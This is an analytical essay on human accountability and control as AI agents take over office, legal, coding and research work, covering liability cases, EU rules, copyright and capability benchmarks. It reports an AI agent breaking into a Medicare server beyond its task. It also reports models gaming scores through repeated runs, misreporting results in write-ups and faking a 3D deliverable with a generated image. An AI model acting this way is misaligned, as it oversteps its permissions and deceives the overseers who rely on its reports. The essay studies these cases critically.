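Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that people were "passing the buck" and making more work for somebody else. But the experiment rewarded managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, so those who knew they had checked badly were right to request one.

The result is also less certain than some summaries suggest. If 23% of the people in the experiment came from organisations with AI on their charts, each label was tested on only about 60 people from such organisations. These organisations differ from others in many ways, although company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern. The paper was also a preliminary draft. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice from BCG, the consultancy where several of the researchers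 work, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect was limited to those from organisations with AI on their charts.

Besides the label, the two AI descriptions differed in who wrote the drafts. The manager had used the AI to write them in the "tool" version, while ALEX-3 had written them in the "employee" version. Managers may therefore have checked more carefully because they saw themselves as having asked for the work, regardless of what the software was called.

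The same manager might feel less responsible while she reviews ALEX-3's work and still get all the blame when it turns out to be wrong. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an "accountability wedge", because people can see an AI as responsible but can't discipline or penalize it.

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles advises giving every agent an owner who answers for its mistakes, which would stop people from assuming that somebody else is responsible for the work. But if the owner has 90 seconds to check each letter, naming her only decides in advance who will be blamed.

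### What European law will require

The oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act are meant to ensure that the people responsible for overseeing an AI are able to do it. The rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and would almost certainly not apply to the Friday letters.

*Article 14* of the Act applies to the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

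The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

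A company therefore couldn't comply by having a trainee approve decisions that she had no power to reject. It is less clear whether it could comply by giving a qualified person 90 seconds for each decision. Article 26 doesn't mention time, though a regulator could argue that sufficient time is part of the necessary support.

Neither article's duties apply yet. They were due to begin taking effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

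Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) think the Act puts too much of the duty to deal with automation bias on providers. People may accept wrong answers because of how an office organises the work, which the provider doesn't control. They also point out that a duty to make people aware of something would be hard to enforce. Awareness may not be enough, since even doctors trained to question AI output did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

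The oversight rules also don't specify who compensates a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like the €12,000 on the desks, so contract and negligence law still matter a great deal.

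### Who pays when an AI misinforms a customer?

An early answer came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

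The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the evidence didn't show what kind of software the chatbot used. But the reasoning would apply equally to a language model. It also suggests the furniture company couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming its agent, although it might recover some of the money from a supplier if their contract allowed that.

A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot may be in a stronger position. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI. The company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist had quickly found that the claim was false. A defamation case raises different legal questions from a dispute over a fare, so the two rulings don't conflict. But in both, it mattered whether the reader could reasonably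 have been expected to check the answer.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One did the research and asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. The other signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, largely because they kept defending the decisions after the court questioned them.

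In the English case of *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the client used AI to do some of the legal research himself, and his solicitor relied on it. Of the 45 cases they cited, 18 didn't exist. The client apologised and took responsibility, but the judges still held the solicitor to his own duty to check and referred him to his professional regulator.

Missing an opponent's false citations can also be expensive. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after ChatGPT added false quotations to his draft. His opponents also asked for their legal costs, but the court refused, noting that they hadn't spotted the false citations either.

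Some judges have decided that fines aren't enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations.

These decisions depended on who had put their name to the document and whether they had checked it. Who typed the prompt made little difference. This standard is fairly easy to justify for citations, because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists. It would be harder to justify if the AI had summarised 100,000 documents and the lawyer could only have found the error by reading them all.

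### Does the person who prompts count as the author?

In the United States, copyright protects only work with a human author. A person who writes a detailed prompt contributes to the result, but the US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report on copyright and AI that prompts alone don't currently give people enough control over the output to count as its authors.

The Office starts from an old rule that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. It treats most prompts as instructions that convey ideas. One of its examples is a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the AI supplied them. The AI also added an unrequested human hand to hold the newspaper.

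The US Copyright Office doesn't think that a user becomes the author of a picture by prompting repeatedly and choosing the best of 50 results. Her time and effort don't count, because copyright protects original expression, not hard work. Each revised prompt also gives her another result to choose from without giving her more control over how the AI makes it, which the Office compares to "re-rolling" dice.

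People can still get copyright protection for what they contribute themselves. This may include the parts of their own drawing that remain visible in the AI's version, or substantial changes they make afterwards. The Copyright Office also left open the possibility that future systems will give users enough control through prompts alone.

Opponents of this view say artists have never controlled everything. Jackson Pollock, for example, didn't decide exactly where each drop of paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved the paint with his own body. Photography may be a better comparison. A photographer doesn't draw the image either, but in 1884 the Supreme Court recognised a photographer as the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, costume and light.

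The image experiments described earlier also suggest that the comparison with dice goes too far, because changing a prompt's wording systematically affected how closely people could copy a picture. But the effect was small, and people can influence an image without determining how it looks.

Jason Allen took this argument to court. He used Midjourney, an image generator, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. By his account, he entered at least 624 prompts and revisions. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he wouldn't exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. He sued in September 2024 (*Allen v. Perlmutter*), and in 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial. He argues that he had a picture in mind and directed the AI until it produced it.

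Allen's case differs from that of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who named his machine as the only author of an image. Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* that an appeals court ruled against Thaler in 2025 and that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The refusal leaves the ruling in place but doesn't endorse its reasoning. It also doesn't settle Allen's question, because Thaler hadn't asked the Office to recognise a human author. Mills also describes the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, for which the Office protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the AI-generated pictures.

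The Copyright Office's test is particularly hard for prompted work to meet because of how people now divide the work with AI. In Claude Code, people make most of the planning decisions, which are closer to ideas, and few of the execution decisions, which are closer to expression. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief may therefore own no copyright in its sentences but still be responsible to the court for all of them. The rules differ because copyright determines who can stop others from copying the text, while responsibility to the court protects people who have to rely on it.

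### The Medicare breach

In the cases so far, a person at least sent, signed or published the output, but nobody did in an incident in Australia. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

The agent's task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

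OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address where the public can report security problems. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for its response and promised to set up an Australian task force. Its chief strategy officer was also due to appear before a government committee. The government wanted to bring criminal charges if it could, but in late September it still hadn't determined who was legally responsible.

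Computer crime laws are usually written for people who meant to break in. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended to get access and knew that it was unauthorised. Asking an agent to research medical spending doesn't show that intent or knowledge. The agent carried out the steps of a break-in, but prosecutors can't charge it because it is software.

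The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had reported the breach too slowly and in the wrong way. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, including one to look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

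Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. If someone working for a company pays a bribe for its benefit, the company is guilty even if its directors knew nothing, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar rule for AI would let a court ask what precautions OpenAI had taken, without having to find a person who wanted the agent to break in. The rule could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless it came with a duty to report them and a penalty for hiding them.

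The Medicare case is simpler than many future ones will probably be, because OpenAI built the agent, ran it and chose to do so without the usual safeguards. If an agent had instead broken into the same website while researching the hospital furniture market for the sales manager, she would have chosen the task, her employer would have given the agent its access, and another company would have trained it. The manager would be the easiest of the three to find, but a new offence would have to specify which of them should have prevented the break-in.

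## Do humans remain the end-to-end agents?

The law usually holds a person or a company responsible for what an AI does, but that doesn't show who carried out the task from start to finish. The best-known answer comes from Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and angel investor, who argued in 2025 that AI does tasks "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end". In his view, people still do the prompting and verifying at either end, and businesses spend more on both as AI speeds up the middle.

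In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan writes that the agents of the time couldn't set complex goals or properly verify their output. People also had to connect AI to their other systems, notice what was happening around them and type it into a prompt. He concludes that AI amplifies its user's intelligence and isn't truly an agent.

The essay lists one investor's observations, without data, and Srinivasan didn't claim that they would always hold. He ends an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI*, by warning that everything could change if AI starts to prompt and verify itself. AI now does this to some extent, as agents look up much of their own context and fix some of their own errors, as with the refunds in the October report.

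The claim is also hard to test because "the middle" can grow. In a chat it was a single reply, but in Claude Code it can be a hundred actions. If "the ends" means whatever people still do, the claim will always be true, even if people only press a button.

### Five tests

Splitting the claim into five questions is one way to make it testable. When the manager wrote her report by hand, she was the answer to all five.

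| Question | In the monthly sales report |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | Somebody decides to explain why sales in the north fell |
| Who starts the work? | Somebody types a prompt, or a timer sets off the agent |
| Who carries the context and joins the parts? | Somebody remembers the refund rule and makes the text agree with the chart |
| Who decides it is done? | Somebody judges that the third version is good enough |
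| Who bears the consequences? | The directors question somebody about a wrong figure |

Starting the work probably matters least. A thermostat turns on the heating, but it doesn't decide how warm the house should be.

Bearing the consequences matters more, but it counts for little if a person passes no other test. In many countries a company can appoint a nominee director, who signs the documents and may be liable for them while somebody else runs the business. The manager who approved the Friday letters was in nearly the same position. Her agency was nominal because she answered for decisions she had no real chance to make.

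The answer to this question also hardly changes when the work does, because people and companies will bear the consequences however little they did.

### Tools that become agents

People were arguing about this division long before AI could do much office work. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool AI" from "agent AI" in his essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows a person the result and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than most people but leaves the driver free to ignore them. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI could work as a tool, and that this would be safer.

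The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would tend to turn tools into agents because agents perform better. Agents are faster, since a tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action. They are also better at finding answers, because an AI that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which programs to use will learn more than one that can only work with what it has. Even someone who only wants advice therefore has a reason to prefer an agent.

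Gwern's prediction has held up well. The early chat systems were tools in Karnofsky's sense, but many of their users have moved to agents and stopped approving each action. One reason is clear from the chain calculation, where the manager more than doubled her time on the report by keeping a single step for herself.

But Gwern's argument is stronger for decisions within a task than for the choice of task. An agent that can query the order database will find out sooner why sales fell in the north, but that access gives it no obvious advantage in deciding whether the directors should spend their meeting on the north or on hiring.

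K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a third possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate, another might design products, and others might develop new services. Together they could do almost any work without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. People would set the goals and choose among the options. Drexler also thought people could oversee rapid AI development without approving every step.

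Gwern was right that people would want AI to act, and most of what people now give to agents resembles Drexler's bounded tasks. But Drexler's account leaves open who joins the services together. The October report might need one service to fetch the orders, another to analyse them and a third to write. Whoever passes the work between them has to know what the report is for. If an AI does that too, people still set the goal and make the final choice, but they don't see most of the work in between.

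### An owner and her manager

A person can lose sight of the middle of a task and still be its agent. a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026) describes a 2026 interview in which Srinivasan discussed why AI makes everyone a chief executive. Business owners have an even older version of the same arrangement.

Suppose the owner of the furniture company hires a man to run it. She makes a dozen decisions a year and he makes thousands. She still controls the business if she tells him what she wants from it, sees accounts that he didn't prepare alone and can replace him.

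She could lose this control even if he never disobeyed her. He might write every report she reads. He might be the only person who knows the suppliers, so she can't risk dismissing him. Or he might bring her a strategy every January, and she might sign it because she no longer knows enough to suggest another. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described something similar in many large American companies, whose shareholders were so numerous and scattered that the managers were effectively in control.

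The number of decisions the owner makes matters less than whether the work would change if she changed her mind, and whether she would learn of something she objected to in time to stop it. The 70% share of planning decisions that Anthropic measured doesn't show whether either condition is met. A person may meet both while making only 5% of the decisions, or fail both while making 70% by choosing from the AI's lists.

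The comparison between an AI and a human manager has limits. A human manager can lose his job or reputation, so he has his own reasons to ask whether the owner still wants what she wanted last year. He also makes his mistakes one at a time, whereas dozens of copies of an AI can make the same mistake at once.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the clearest recent case of near-total delegation. Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once, and the new version was ready to merge into the main code after 11 days in May 2026. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

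Rewrites often overrun. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must also have. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for the old program to gain features.

Sumner chose the objective himself. He was tired of worrying about crashes, and Rust, the new language, rejects many of the memory errors that caused them. Before translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert each pattern in the old code, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide for its other copies. He read the guide, tried the method on three files and then applied it to all 1,448.

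For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for errors. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another copy made the corrections.

About two minutes into the full run, the copies began interfering with one another's work because they were sharing the same files. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and looking for problems. When he found one, he changed the process that had produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

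He couldn't have read all the new code. The new version added just over a million lines, and reading one line per second without sleep would have taken more than 11 days. He relied on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. Once they all passed, he confirmed that the tests had really run, tried some commands himself and merged the code, but he still wasn't confident enough to release it to users.

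His caution made sense, because the translation had introduced 19 known faults in features that used to work, and a million successful checks had not caught them. Most of the faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The team has fixed them all.

Sumner was the end-to-end agent of this project even though Claude wrote the code. The copies of Claude knew far more than he did about any particular file and did most of the work of joining the parts. But he knew what the project was for, intervened when the parts didn't fit, and decided what evidence he needed before accepting the result.

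Few projects have conditions this favourable. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, and the old program was an almost complete specification for the new one. He also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model the company hadn't yet released. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", so a less experienced person probably couldn't get the same result with a one-line request.

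### Work that starts by itself

Sumner started the translation, but a growing amount of AI work begins without anyone asking for it that day. In February 2026 GitHub released a preview of "agentic workflows", in which a developer describes a recurring job in ordinary language and chooses what triggers it, such as a new bug report or the time of day. By default the agent can only read the project. The developer must specify any changes it may propose, and a person decides whether to merge them.

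Bun's team has a similar arrangement for finding faults. A program called a fuzzer feeds strange input to Bun around the clock. When something breaks, the fuzzer passes the fault to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for people to review. By July the fuzzer had run the relevant parts of Bun 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Nobody at Bun started those 15 repairs individually, but the team chose what to look for and decides whether to accept each repair, so it has lost very little control. Fifteen proposals are also few enough for people to read.

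The bigger risk is that the objective goes out of date. If the directors stop reading the monthly sales report, a scheduled agent will keep producing it. The Anthropic employee whom agents kept asking for T-shirts had a similar problem. In such cases, the person who chose the objective no longer holds it, and neither does the agent carrying it out. An expiry date on each schedule would at least make somebody decide whether the work is still worth doing.

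### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

AI companies are also using AI to develop AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also proposes ways to measure how well people oversee agents.

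According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, work counts as "led" by AI at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI automates each one. At level 4, the AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, and people only supervise. At level 5, it needs no human involvement, and Anthropic found no work at that level.

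Under the definition behind the 26% figure, work can count as led by Claude even when a researcher chooses the question, gives Claude a paragraph of instructions and judges the answer. In everyday language, the researcher would be leading that project, because they decide where it is going. The 26% therefore mainly measures who does the work between the instructions and the final judgment.

Anthropic produced the estimate by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July records and grouping them into a few hundred kinds. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic's own product was therefore rating itself, and the records it used may leave out conversations in which somebody changed the plan.

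The rise from under 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than it was. A task counts only when it moves from level 3 to level 4, so a modest improvement can add many tasks that were just below the threshold. More than 90% of the work already involved at least close collaboration with AI.

The supervision also depends heavily on AI. IT之家 reports that in August one system analysed more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of those reach a person. These systems screen for dangerous behaviour, not bad research, and employees also see their own agents' results. But at this scale, AI largely determines which warning signs people see.

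An outside assessment gives some support to the idea that AI is speeding up the work. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's researchers think AI's help explains much of the increase. Anthropic let METR study internal data and interview employees, but before publication it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the removed evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way.

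Faster progress doesn't show who directs the work. A company could double its pace because Claude chooses better projects, or because Claude takes half the time to complete the projects that people choose.

### When the agent decides that it has finished

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project, using the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It was given $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who had already spent months on each question then graded the result.

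Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their early ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But the agents tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.

The agents were particularly bad at deciding when they were done. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished early, with more than half of the model budget left. They had AI reviewers assess their drafts over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

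The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the AI reviewers had no such stake and found many of the same faults. Two papers are a small sample, although a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The models are also no longer the strongest available.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a much clearer measure of success. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

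Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After accounting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. If a useless method scores 50 on average, and chance typically moves the score by two points between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 53, which looks like a small discovery. Fable 5's notes describe its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

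GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data, but they still didn't match its results. Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without saying where it came from. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast and that these models do far better than those of a year earlier. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the verdict on whether AI could take over this work as "not yet".

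Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading AI model into engineering and research, and the two trials suggest that agents are much further along in engineering than in research. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, since AI has also solved hard mathematical problems from a single prompt. A computer can often check a mathematical proof, and Bun had tests to check the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether a finding mattered. Epoch's agents had a score, but they could inflate it, and nobody stopped them while they were working.

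### The answers differ by test

The table applies the five questions to these cases. The Anthropic column shows what the company's definition of "led" implies, because Anthropic hasn't published who did each part of each task.

| | Bun translation | Bun's automatic repairs | Work led by Claude at Anthropic | Research trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the objective | Sumner | Bun's team | Probably people in most cases | The researchers |
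| Starts the work | Sumner | A program | Unknown | The researchers |
| Joins the parts | Mostly Claude | Claude | Mostly Claude | The agents, often badly |
| Decides it is done | Sumner, using tests | The people who review it | Supervisors | The agents, too early |
| Bears the consequences | Sumner, Anthropic and Bun's users | Anthropic and Bun's users | Anthropic and its customers | The researchers |

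People still choose the objectives, at least where someone has recorded who chose them. An AI might be able to choose them too. Sumner and the researchers never asked it to, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents came up with sensible directions once they had a question. People may keep this role because they want things and are entitled to decide what their own companies do, rather than because they are better at it.

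People no longer have to start the work. They lose little as long as someone can stop a workflow and occasionally asks whether it should still be running.

AI now does most of the work of keeping track of context and connecting the parts, at least in software. Srinivasan's description, in which people supply the context and connect the systems, is most out of date here. But an agent can still lose track of its instructions over several days, and in the Bun project a person had to notice when the agents were interfering with one another.

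People and companies still bear the consequences, as do users who had no part in the work. That is very weak evidence about whether anyone is in control, for the same reasons as with the nominee director.

People still made the most difference in deciding when the work was done. Sumner could decide this without reading a million lines because he had tests he trusted and checked that the agents hadn't passed them by skipping some. In the research trials, people made the same kind of check only after the agents said they were finished.

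## Under what conditions does this division of labour stop holding?

Sumner kept control of the Bun translation because he knew what he wanted and had tests he could trust. This division of labour, in which people specify and check while AI does most of the rest, could end in two ways.

This division of labour can end in two ways. In a handover, the AI takes over specifying and checking because it does them well. If the manager's corrections no longer improve the October report, and an agent is better than she is at finding out what the directors want to know, she can leave both jobs to it. Something like this happened in chess once people who overruled the program mostly made its moves worse. In nominal control, people keep both jobs but hardly affect the result. The manager was already close to this when she approved the Friday letters.

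The two cases can look the same in a company's records, because the manager approves nearly everything in both. Her employer could tell them apart by sending half the letters without her approval for a few months, then having someone carefully check a large sample from each half. If the approved letters have clearly fewer errors, she still makes a difference. If one letter in 1,000 is wrong in both halves, she has almost nothing to correct. If one in ten is wrong in both, she is missing errors.

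### Reliability over long tasks

People check work in progress partly because small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete the same task correctly 99% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Real agents do better than this because they notice and fix some of their mistakes. If an agent fixes nine out of ten, its success rate over the same 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Better self-correction could therefore make many human checks unnecessary, even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

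METR measures how far agents can get with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Experts do a set of mostly software tasks while METR records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

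chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run. On tasks they can do, agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The length of task GPT-5 can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025). Someone who can't accept one wrong report in five therefore can't rely on the 50% figure. The two horizons make k about 0.8, and if the curve kept that shape, GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. That last figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

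Failures also depend on the task more than the 99% example suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A person who could tell in advance which tasks it always gets right could stop checking those.

Horizons have since become much longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with five hours for the previous best model. The estimate's uncertainty range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks were becoming too easy.

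METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

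The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI has almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

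An agent that can complete week-long tasks in METR's tests may not manage a week's work in an office. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of the organisation. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. OpenAI instead looked at work its researchers had delegated. Agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

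The gap is even larger at an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives ratios that imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Naam addresses the objection that some requests are impossible, perhaps because the data no longer exist. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The short horizons may therefore partly reflect impossible requests, though somebody still has to notice them.

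### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real freelance work. It contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each. People compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

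The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with the newest results, from Hinchcliffe's *The Labor Cliff* (2026).

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
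| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best rate has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but better models explain only part of the increase. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents better tools, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise their work.

Time horizons don't work for these projects, because the models' success rates don't fall as the work takes people longer. AI may take minutes to finish digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly. So outside fields like coding, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

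In the Center for AI Safety's tests, agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output, and they did better when a separate critic reviewed it and made them revise. But an AI judge built to replace the human judges accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D model to catch this.

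A newer AI judge might do better. If AI and human judges began to accept the same projects, that would be good evidence that checking was passing from people to AI. It would be much weaker evidence of the same shift in specification, because every project starts with a client's brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) make the related point in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

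### Success that a machine can check

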